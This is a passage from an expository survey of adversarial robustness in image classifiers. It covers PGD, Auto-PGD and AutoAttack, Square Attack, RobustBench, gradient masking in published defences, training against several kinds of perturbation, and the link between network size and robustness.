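Croce and Hein used a similar attack to measure the benefit of targeting on a CIFAR-10 network from MIT. The untargeted attack with five restarts left 46.03% accuracy, while targeting each of the nine wrong classes once left 44.28%. On MNIST, targeting did slightly worse, leaving 90.57% accuracy compared with 89.75% for the untargeted attack. Moving toward the wrong class is therefore not the main reason PGD misses errors on MNIST.

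Diversified starts change how PGD's starting points are chosen. Random points in the ball may differ in their pixels but all produce nearly the same logits. Yusuke Tashiro's entry first takes a few gradient steps that push the logits in a random direction, so that the starting points also differ in the network's output, and then runs ordinary PGD from there.

Zheng's Distributionally Adversarial Attack treats the adversarial examples as samples from a probability distribution and tries to find the distribution with the highest loss. Standard PGD moves each image independently, whereas this attack adds a term to each step that depends on the other images. A later, adaptive version reached 88.06% on MNIST.

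A gradient describes the loss at one point, and can be misleading if the slope changes a short distance away. Interval attacks use interval analysis to compute bounds on the network's outputs over a small region around the current image. They use these bounds to move towards promising regions, then search those regions with PGD.

### Auto-PGD's adaptive step size

Croce and Hein concentrated on the step size. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball, and checks at fixed points whether to halve it. In a 100-step attack, the checks come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and APGD did not halve the step size at that check. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found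 so far.

APGD also uses momentum. It computes an ordinary PGD step, takes 75% of that movement, and adds 25% of the previous movement. The user chooses only the number of steps, which removes one common way of making a defence look strong by accident.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 1,000 test images for each of several robust networks, including the two from MIT. They gave PGD the same momentum, 1,000 steps, and seven fixed step sizes ranging from ε/100 to 2ε. APGD reached the highest average cross-entropy on every network, while PGD levelled off at lower values with every step size. This weakens part of the 2017 evidence, because Mądry and colleagues had treated the early plateau of the loss as a sign that PGD had found a maximum, but a better-tuned search could still raise the loss.

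Over 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD lowered average accuracy only slightly more than the best version of PGD with a fixed step size, to 54.00% rather than 54.84%, when both used cross-entropy and the same number of steps and restarts. Replacing the cross-entropy with another loss had a larger effect, lowering the average for APGD to 48.53%. Most of that drop probably comes from defences that disrupt the cross-entropy gradient, because changing the loss made little difference on the MIT networks.

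The replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. If the correct class has the highest logit, the loss is

−(correct logit − second-highest logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this value unchanged, but would make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss round to zero in computer arithmetic, as happened with defensive distillation. The DLR loss becomes positive only when the network makes an error.

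### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. The first is a single 100-step run of APGD with cross-entropy. The second is APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which takes 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes.

The third is FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than maximising a loss inside the ball, and then checks whether that change fits within the budget. It uses gradients to approximate the boundary between the correct class and a target class as a flat surface, and moves towards the nearest point on that surface. For the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and a margin of 0.8, the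 approximation is exact and the smallest ℓ∞ change is 0.8/3, or about 0.27. On a deep network, FAB has to repeat the approximation many times.

The fourth part, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein included it because different attacks often fail on different images, and some networks defeat one kind of attack completely.

The MIT networks that Croce and Hein tested were almost certainly the ones from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges. They list the CIFAR-10 network with 87.14% clean accuracy and a previously reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, which is exactly the challenge's figure for 20-step PGD. The reported accuracy of their MNIST network, 89.62%, also matches the challenge's figure for PGD with 50 restarts. The main results of the 2017 paper used a different PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Comparing AutoAttack's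 result with that 45.8% would make its improvement over PGD look smaller than it was.

| Attack | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 92.52 | 47.04 |
| The same with restarts (50 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 89.62 | 45.21 |
| APGD with cross-entropy, one run | 90.57 | 44.75 |
| Targeted APGD with DLR loss | 90.57 | 44.28 |
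| Targeted FAB | 93.69 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack, one run | 88.56 | 53.10 |
| All four parts of AutoAttack | 88.50 | 44.04 |

On CIFAR-10, one run of APGD with cross-entropy found more errors than ten restarts of the shorter PGD attack, in half as many total steps. The three gradient-based parts of AutoAttack ended within half a point of one another. On MNIST, however, the gradient-free attack was two points ahead of all three.

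### An attack without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. The attacker sees the network's score for each class but not its weights or gradients. The attack begins by adding vertical stripes, one pixel wide, of +ε or −ε at random. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets the perturbation of all its pixels to +ε or −ε, chosen separately for each colour channel. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the other classes shrinks.

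The squares get smaller as the search proceeds. On MNIST, they start 25 pixels wide in a 28-by-28 image. Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter in the first layer takes a small square patch as input, and a square region covers more complete patches than any other shape of the same area. On an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries per image, compared with 401 when changing the same number of scattered pixels, each in a random direction.

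Mądry and colleagues expected attackers without gradients to be weaker, and said their robustness guarantee would be even stronger against them. That was right for the CIFAR-10 network, where Square Attack left nine points more accuracy than AutoAttack. But on MNIST, a single Square Attack run of up to 5,000 queries left 88.56% accuracy, compared with 89.62% for PGD with 50 restarts. PGD also used more computation. Its 50 runs of 100 steps required 5,000 gradients, each with a forward and a backward pass, while a query needs only a forward pass. With 50 restarts and 20,000 queries per run, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.25%.

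The threshold filters that the MNIST network learned probably explain much of this. Suppose a filter computes max(0, x − 0.5) and a grey pixel at the edge of a pen stroke has brightness x = 0.3. Raising the pixel to the limit of 0.6 would change the filter's output from 0 to 0.1. But the gradient at 0.3 is zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to move the pixel unless the random start puts it above 0.5. Square Attack tries the full change and compares the scores. This would also explain why random restarts helped PGD so much on MNIST.

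The problem is far worse for changes limited by Euclidean distance. The 2017 paper reported fairly good accuracy for the MNIST network even at a Euclidean budget of 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the network at smaller budgets with a Euclidean version of Square Attack.

| Euclidean budget | PGD, one start (%) | PGD, 100 starts (%) | Square Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6 | 59.8 | 16.7 |
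| 2.5 | 69.2 | 36.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.0 | 57.6 | 12.7 | 0.6 |

The reported Euclidean robustness was therefore an artifact of gradient masking. This doesn't contradict the claim about the ℓ∞ ball used in training, but it shows that PGD training can produce a network for which PGD is a poor test of robustness. Gradient-free attacks aren't always stronger, however. At a budget of 2.5, two other gradient-free methods left 75.8% and 94.9% accuracy, making both weaker attacks than a single run of PGD.

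Strictly speaking, Square Attack can't refute a conjecture about first-order attacks, but it does show that there were still adversarial examples for better gradient attacks to find. Several gradient attacks did find them, including PGD with diversified starts and the adaptive distributional attack, which both reduced accuracy to slightly below Square Attack's 88.25%.

### RobustBench as a common test

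The challenges gave many attacks a common target but covered only two networks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a permanent leaderboard that compares many networks under the same attack. The organisers run this attack, AutoAttack, on each submitted network themselves instead of relying on the submitters' figures. The leaderboard covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with separate rankings for ℓ∞ changes, Euclidean changes and common image corruptions such as noise. By 2021 it had more than 120 evaluations.

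RobustBench generally accepts only classifiers that have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, give the same output each time for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation procedure. The organisers argue that defences that break these rules usually make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. The rules may exclude an unusual defence that is sound, but they make the remaining results easier to compare.

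Researchers can submit stronger attacks on networks listed on RobustBench, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest accuracy beside AutoAttack's. The difference is a rough measure of how often AutoAttack misses an adversarial example. For eleven of the CIFAR-10 entries, adding MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points. The gap is 0.4 to 11.1 points for five other entries, but those networks contain unusual components or combine several classifiers. For conventional adversarially trained networks, the strongest gradient attacks now give nearly the same accuracy.

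The organisers also look for signs that AutoAttack itself is overestimating robustness. One such sign is that a gradient-free attack does better than the gradient-based ones. This happens on the MIT group's MNIST network but not on its CIFAR-10 network, which is a reason to trust the CIFAR-10 figure more.

### How large is the gap?

RobustBench still lists 44.04% as the lowest known accuracy for the MIT CIFAR-10 network, 3.00 points below the challenge's first PGD entry and 1.17 points below PGD with ten restarts. Among images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, PGD with restarts caused 97% as many errors as AutoAttack, and a single 20-step run caused 93% as many. Mądry and colleagues did not define how much better an attack must be to count as "significantly" better, but their conjecture held up well on this network.

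PGD did less well on MNIST. With 50 restarts, it caused 85% as many errors as the best attack on the leaderboard. A single 100-step run caused only 57% as many, so relying on it would have underestimated the number of vulnerable images by nearly half. The difference in accuracy is small because the network misclassifies few images even under attack.

Other adversarially trained networks score a few points lower under AutoAttack than their developers reported. A CIFAR-10 network from MIT's Robustness library fell from 53.29% to 49.25%, and its ImageNet counterpart, at ε = 4, from 33.38% to 27.6%. The CIFAR-10 network of Wong and colleagues, which trained with a single-step attack, fell from 46.06% to 43.21%. None of these three lost more than six points, so the expectation that adversarial training protects against first-order attacks in general was broadly right, although the reported accuracies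 were too high because the original tests were too weak.

Errors of this size can still change a comparison between methods. A network from "free" training had a reported accuracy of 46.19%, less than a point below the MIT network's 47.04%. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 41.47%, 2.57 points below the MIT network's under the same attack. Many claimed improvements in adversarial training are smaller than this gap.

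The two MIT networks are also unusual because it became common practice to test new ℓ∞ attacks on them. Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks may have overfitted to them as a result. An attack tuned to one network still gives a valid upper limit on that network's robust accuracy, but it may lose its advantage over PGD on other networks. The last five entries in the table, at the top of the MNIST leaderboard, span less than half a point. Such small differences are therefore weak evidence about which attack is best in general.

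Close agreement between attacks doesn't prove that they have found every adversarial example. Most of them follow gradients from points inside the same ball, so they could all miss the same examples. This happened on MNIST, where a method that didn't use gradients found adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks had missed.

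## When does PGD make a weak defence look strong?

PGD may fail to fool a network because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the gradient doesn't lead to one. The measured accuracy is the same either way. After PGD and similar attacks became the standard test, researchers also used them on defences that worked quite differently from PGD training, and many of those scored well because they disrupted the gradient.

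*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes two forms of gradient masking. A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, as happened with FGSM training, or its designers can build in a component that makes masking unavoidable. The paper calls the second form obfuscated gradients.

### How an attack loses the gradient

Some defences process the image with a function that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. Pixels of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the pixel. But an attacker with a budget of 0.04 can raise 0.52 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the network's input by 0.1.

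Athalye and colleagues address this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the defence unchanged to compute the network's output, but replaces the function that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth one when it computes the gradient. For rounding, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps.

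If a defence resizes the image at random or switches off random units in the network, each pass gives a different gradient, so a step that raises the loss for one random draw may lower it for the next. Attackers can instead follow the gradient averaged over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Other defences clean the image by running a network or an optimisation procedure many times. Backpropagating through all the repetitions multiplies many derivatives together, and the product may vanish or explode. An attacker can approximate the whole cleaning step with BPDA, or search only among images that the cleaning leaves unchanged.

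Even a classifier made of smooth functions can have a useless gradient if its loss is saturated, as with defensive distillation. Suppose an attacker has a budget of 0.3 against the linear classifier with weights (2, −1) at the point (0.5, 0.2), where the margin is 0.8. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the input is (−0.62, 0.31). An FGSM step moves the point to (0.2, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1 and the classifier is wrong.

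Multiplying both weights by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, including the error at (0.2, 0.5), but raises the margin at the original point to 800. Both entries of the gradient then contain the factor 1/(1 + e⁸⁰⁰), about 10⁻³⁴⁷, which a computer rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM doesn't move the point. PGD does little better, because in 32-bit arithmetic only about 3% of random starting points in the ball have a nonzero gradient.

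*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tested almost exactly this on an ordinary classifier of film reviews, scaling up the logits at test time without changing the weights. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96% because no prediction changed, but accuracy under the spelling attack DeepWordBug rose from 20.11% to 65.60%. Scaling the logits down until both classes had a probability of almost exactly 50% also raised accuracy under attack, to 32.18%.

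An attack with poor settings can fail even when a network's gradients are fine. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined a group of networks trained to make diverse predictions. The defence's designers had tested it using attacks with ten steps of size ε/10. Starting from the original image, such an attack can change a pixel by the full ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, three repetitions of the attack lowered it to 7%, and a newer attack on the remaining images lowered it to 0%.

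### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues' new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. The table shows five of the seven, without additional adversarial training. The original figure for activation pruning comes from RobustML, a public list of defences and their claims.

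| Defence | Obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy in the original tests (%) | Accuracy under the new attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Discrete pixel values | 50 | 0 |
| Image transformations | Non-differentiable and random steps | over 60 | 0 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random removal of units | 51 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding | Random image size | 32.8 | 0.0 |
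| PixelDefend | Long cleaning procedure | 46 | 9 |

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with a similar image from a generative network before classifying it. The attack worked on 45% of images. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the network can generate, which a perfect replacement step would leave unchanged. The real step is an imprecise search that sometimes destroys the adversarial change, so the attack failed on the other 55% more because of the search's errors than because of the idea behind the defence.

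Thermometer encoding also shows how masked gradients can spoil min-max training. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the digits 1111110000, which mark the thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers trained a network on adversarial examples from an attack they wrote for this encoding, and the network kept 80% accuracy under that attack. BPDA reduced the accuracy to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for PGD training alone. The training attack had solved the inner maximisation badly, so the network never learned to withstand the harder examples.

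The original tests already contained a warning. Adversarial examples from an ordinary PGD-trained network had lowered the accuracy of the thermometer network to 67%, although an attack with full access should never do worse than a transfer attack. Athalye and colleagues list several other signs of this kind:

- a one-step attack beats a multi-step attack;
- random sampling in the ball finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none;
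- a larger budget barely raises the attack's success rate;
- an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

None of these signs of gradient masking would appear if the attack solved the inner maximisation well. For example, a larger ball contains the smaller one, so the worst loss cannot fall as the budget grows. But a defence may mask its gradients without showing any of these signs.

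PGD training was one of the two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients. The other, a related method that trains partly on adversarial examples from an earlier network, kept only 15% accuracy at about half the usual budget. PGD training kept 47% on CIFAR-10, close to the 46% that RobustML lists as the MIT group's claim. A PGD-trained network is an ordinary differentiable classifier with nothing added to it. Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend, and had made only a modest claim, conceding that an attacker could fool the network on more than half of the test images.

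### Thirteen more defences

Designers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with such a test. Tramèr, Mądry and their colleagues chose thirteen defences from major conferences to represent different ideas, and circumvented all of them. The designers of twelve of these defences confirmed the results.

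One defence, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and its gradient at one point is a poor guide to how it behaves nearby. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed slope from 20,000 small changes to the image at each of 100 PGD steps, about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had gone through adversarial training, which would normally have left it fairly robust, so adding k-winners-take-all made it much less robust.

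Other defences looked strong because the original attack optimised the wrong objective. One defence used a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class flagged it. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to fool every detector at once, although only the predicted class's detector had to be fooled. Targeting each wrong class and its detector in turn lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

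Another defence had reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can get more than one image in ten right. The reported accuracy therefore proved that the attack used to test the defence had failed. At the usual budget, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy from 57% to 5%.

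Some defences kept part of their accuracy after they were circumvented. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15%, and attacking the network without the reconstruction step did not lower this. ME-Net therefore seems to have gained some real robustness. Another defence, which averages predictions over mixtures of images, was combined with adversarial training, and the combination's accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9%. Adversarial training alone gave 42.5%, so nearly all of the apparent gain had disappeared.

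RobustBench lists similar cases on CIFAR-10. Its k-winners-take-all network, which differs from Tramèr and colleagues', has 79.28% clean accuracy and 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. One run of APGD combined with 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack lowered its robust accuracy to 7.40%. Four other published defences have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, close to the 0% of an ordinary network. Two of the four appeared at leading conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020.

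### When PGD training masks gradients

PGD training can itself mask a network's gradients for kinds of change not used in training. Square Attack revealed this in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, who had believed the network resisted even Euclidean changes large enough to confuse a person.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, had already tested the network with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The attack succeeded at a median distance of 1.4. A Euclidean version of PGD needed a median of 4.8 on the same network, and the MIT group's own plot had implied more than 5.

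At a Euclidean distance of 1.5, the best combination of attacks left the PGD-trained network with 35% accuracy, compared with 8% for an ordinary network. Schott and colleagues were therefore a little too harsh in concluding that small Euclidean changes fool the two equally easily. But PGD training made the network easier to fool with attacks that alter as few pixels as possible. These attacks needed to change a median of four pixels, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

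In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) traced the masking to the network's threshold filters, which respond only to pixels brighter than about 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are 0 or 1, so an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 leaves nearly all of them between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1. The filters therefore rarely switch on or off, and the loss is smooth for PGD. A Euclidean budget of 2 allows much larger changes to a few pixels, such as raising eleven of them by 0.6 each. This would switch filters on, but their gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD has no information about which pixels to raise.

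An earlier explanation was that PGD-trained networks generally have small gradients. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would not explain why PGD works so well on the same network for ℓ∞ changes.

They also trained their own MNIST networks on different kinds of change. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images for Euclidean changes of up to 2. In the last column, an image counts as misclassified if any Euclidean attack on it succeeded.

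| Changes used in training | Euclidean PGD (%) | Boundary Attack (%) | All Euclidean attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.1 | 14.0 | 11.3 |
| Euclidean | 74.7 | 81.7 | 71.8 |
| ℓ∞, Euclidean and ℓ1 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 56.0 |

PGD alone makes the ℓ∞ network look the most robust of the three to Euclidean changes, but it is by far the least robust. This is a problem for min-max training because the ℓ∞ network had a lower training loss on Euclidean PGD examples than the network trained on them. Training on Euclidean changes worked because it settled on a worse solution to the minimisation problem. Minimising that loss more successfully could therefore have produced threshold filters and false robustness.

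No such masking appeared on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh attacked an ℓ∞-trained network with changes limited in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. Their two gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 19.4% and 17.6%, while a gradient-free attack reduced it only to 52.7%, so PGD-style attacks were enough to reveal the network's vulnerability.

### Training against several kinds of change

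The min-max objective allows any perturbation set, so the defender can use the union of several sets. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training on this union. The "max" strategy runs one attack for each set and trains on the example with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on the examples from all the attacks.

On MNIST, changes were limited to 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance, 2 in Euclidean distance and 10 in ℓ1 distance. Networks trained against one kind of change reached 91.1%, 71.8% and 78.5% accuracy against that kind, respectively. Against an attacker free to choose among all three, a single network could at best have matched the lowest of these, 71.8%. The network trained with the "max" strategy reached 52.4%, and the one trained with the "avg" strategy reached 49.9%. These figures combine gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. The gradient-free attacks matter because both networks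 had learned threshold filters that masked gradients for ℓ1 and Euclidean changes.

The loss of accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ budget of 4. Networks trained separately for each type of change had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes and 66.2% against ℓ1 changes. One network trained with the "max" strategy had 61.1% accuracy against both, about five points below the best possible result. The ℓ∞-trained network had only 16.4% against both.

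Part of this trade-off may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is for a simple problem with one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.03 times the label and standard deviation 1. Each alone is almost useless, but the sign of their sum is right 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the means of all the weak features while barely affecting the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but would need a budget of 600 to reverse the means of all the weak ones.

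After the ℓ∞ attack, an example labelled +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An example labelled −1 looks the same after the ℓ1 attack. A classifier cannot tell the two apart, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, a total it could also reach by always guessing the same label. Photographs are far more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh do not treat the theorem as evidence that the conflict is inevitable for real images.

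Running a full attack for every kind of change also multiplies the computation, and each attack searches only its own kind of change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* combines them in a single search called multi steepest descent. At each step, the search computes one gradient and uses it to derive a move for each kind of change. The ℓ∞ move shifts every pixel by the same amount, the Euclidean move follows the gradient itself, and the ℓ1 move concentrates on a few pixels. The search projects each result back into its own perturbation set and keeps the one with the highest loss. The next step starts from there, so the attack can switch between kinds of change.

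With this method, accuracy against all three kinds of change was 58.4% on MNIST and 47.0% on CIFAR-10. Earlier approaches reached at most 42.1% and 40.6%, respectively. The MNIST comparison probably overstates the improvement, because Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% for the "max" strategy at the same budgets, though with different attacks and fewer test images. The search still depends on gradients, so it offers no protection against masking.

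### Changes that nobody trained for

Training on a union of several kinds of change covers only the kinds that the defender listed, so the network can still be much weaker against a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had 0.2% accuracy when an attacker could rotate digits by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to three pixels. Training on both ℓ∞ changes and these rotations and shifts raised accuracy to 83.8% against an attacker who had to pick one kind for each image. But an attacker who mixed the two, with a smaller rotation and a smaller ℓ∞ change, lowered it to 62.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same mixture reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%.

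MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds of change at 20 strengths each. These include changes limited by the three standard distances, elastic distortions, colour shifts, and changes limited by a learned measure of visual similarity. The benchmark ranks networks by both average and worst result, and lists the share of the attacks that each defence used in training. As of April 2026, each RobustBench ranking still covered only one kind of change, so a high place in the ℓ∞ ranking is weak evidence of robustness to other kinds.

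### Can a program do the testing?

Good practice now starts with a precise claim, such as 90% accuracy for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 against an attacker who knows the weights. Athalye and colleagues say the claim should not limit the attacker to a few thousand steps of computation, because making an attack slower does not make a network more robust. Testers should also count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does, because two attacks that each succeed on half of the images may together succeed on all of them.

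Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping the adaptive attack simple. Their attacks were closer to plain gradient steps than those the defences' own designers had used, and they spent most of their effort finding a loss that is easy to increase and whose higher values always indicate a stronger attack. They used BPDA only as a last resort. They also advise against copying an attack that broke an earlier defence, which had been a common reason for failed tests.

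"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that tailoring attacks to a defence cannot be automated. AutoAttack's developers had run it on four of the paper's thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the tailored attacks succeeded completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples. More generally, someone who knows a fixed attack can always design a weak defence that blocks it.

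Recent RobustBench entries support the point about fixed attacks. Three of them add a component to an existing adversarially trained network, and the table compares each with the network it was built on.

| Added component | Original network, best known (%) | With the component, AutoAttack (%) | With the component, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
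| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Neural ODE block, on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All three additions appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but better attacks showed that each one reduced it. For MeanSparse, the better attack was APGD with BPDA. For the Neural ODE block, adding adversarial examples computed on the original network was enough. Both techniques were years old, and the tester only had to work out which one fitted. AutoAttack remains a reliable automatic test on conventional networks without such additions.

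The argument against automation is about fixed tools, though. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence was weak, and rewrote the loss until gradient steps succeeded, using only techniques already well known. A program that designs a new attack for each defence would not be a fixed tool, and their 2020 conclusion came before AI agents that can write and test code.

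## Do larger networks become more robust?

A network's capacity limits the functions it can represent, and therefore how low PGD training can bring the robust loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that robustness takmore capacity than ordinary accuracy does. In 2017 they wrote that networks need "significantly larger" capacity to withstand strong attacks, but they dropped "significantly" in a later version of the paper.

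The argument for larger networks is geometric. An ordinary classifier has to separate the images of different classes, while a robust one has to separate the whole balls around them. Suppose two points with label +1 lie at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and a point with label −1 lies at (2, 1). A straight line can separate the two classes. But if an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5, no straight line classifies every perturbed point correctly. The attacker can move the +1 points to (0, −0.5) and (4, 3.5), and a linear classifier that labels both of them +1 must also label their midpoint, (2, 1.5), as +1. The attacker can move the −1 point there too. The squares of possible perturbations around the three points don't overlap, so a bent boundary can still separate the classes.

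Preetum Nakkiran proved in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) that robustness can require a much more complex classifier than accuracy alone does. He constructed tasks in which a simple classifier is highly accurate, even under random noise, but only a more complex one is robust to attack.

Such a task might have 40,000 inputs, each of which equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 51% and its opposite otherwise. The sum of the inputs has the right sign more than 99.99% of the time, because it averages 800 in the direction of the label and has a standard deviation of 200. An attacker who changes each input by 0.03 shifts the sum by 1,200, and accuracy falls to about 2%. Different weights don't solve the problem, because the average margin of a linear classifier is at most 0.02‖w‖₁ and the attack lowers it by 0.03‖w‖₁. A classifier that used a single input would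 be unaffected by the attack but right only 51% of the time. Rounding every input to +1 or −1 before summing removes the attack completely, but it requires a nonlinear step for each input.

The threshold filters in the MIT group's MNIST network do something similar. But Nakkiran's constructions show only that robustness can require more complexity. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does for photographs.

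### The experiments of 2017

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second, and a layer of 64 units. They doubled all three numbers four times, which increased the number of weights from about 13,000 to about 3.3 million. The largest version has the same dimensions as the network in their main results.

With PGD training at ε = 0.3, the smallest networks gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size classified images accurately after ordinary training. The min-max objective explains this, because a network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, which no attack can raise. Another network might give the correct digit a probability of 99% when it withstands the attack and 1% when it doesn't. Its loss would be 0.01 in the first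 case and 4.6 in the second, so it would have to withstand the attack on more than half of the images to bring its average loss below 2.30. A network too small to do that gets a lower loss by ignoring the image.

The robust loss fell as the networks grew, which is what the capacity argument predicts. On CIFAR-10, the group compared only two networks, an ordinary ResNet and a version with ten times as many filters in most layers. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so the wide network had nearly 100 times as many weights. The table shows the results of PGD training.

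| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 79.4 | 87.3 |
| Accuracy under FGSM (%) | 51.7 | 56.1 |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | 43.7 | 45.8 |
| Loss on adversarial training examples | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

The last row strongly supports the claim that capacity helps a network solve the min-max problem. A loss of 0.0218 means the attack used in training fooled the wide network on at most about 3% of the training images (0.0218/0.693). The narrow network could not fit its adversarial examples nearly as well.

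Robustness on new images hardly improved, however. The wide network gained 7.9 percentage points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points under PGD. The PGD attack also changed 47.5% of its correct answers, compared with 45.0% for the narrow network. The wide network had almost solved the training problem but still failed on half of the test images under the same 7-step attack, so poor generalization to new images, rather than capacity, now limited its robustness. Generalizing robustness to new images takes more data than generalizing ordinary accuracy.

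### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke derived a relation between network size and the amount of training data in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of Euclidean distance between inputs. If a classifier's score for an image is 1 and its Lipschitz constant is L, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/L to bring the score to zero.

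Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of inputs per example, and p the number of weights. If a function fits the training labels more closely than their random noise should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the training error lies below the noise level. Merely fitting n labels takes about n weights, but fitting them with a smooth function takes about nd. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each. Leaving out the unknown factors, the bound is about 55 for a network with 50,000 weights, and it drops to 1 only at about 154 million.

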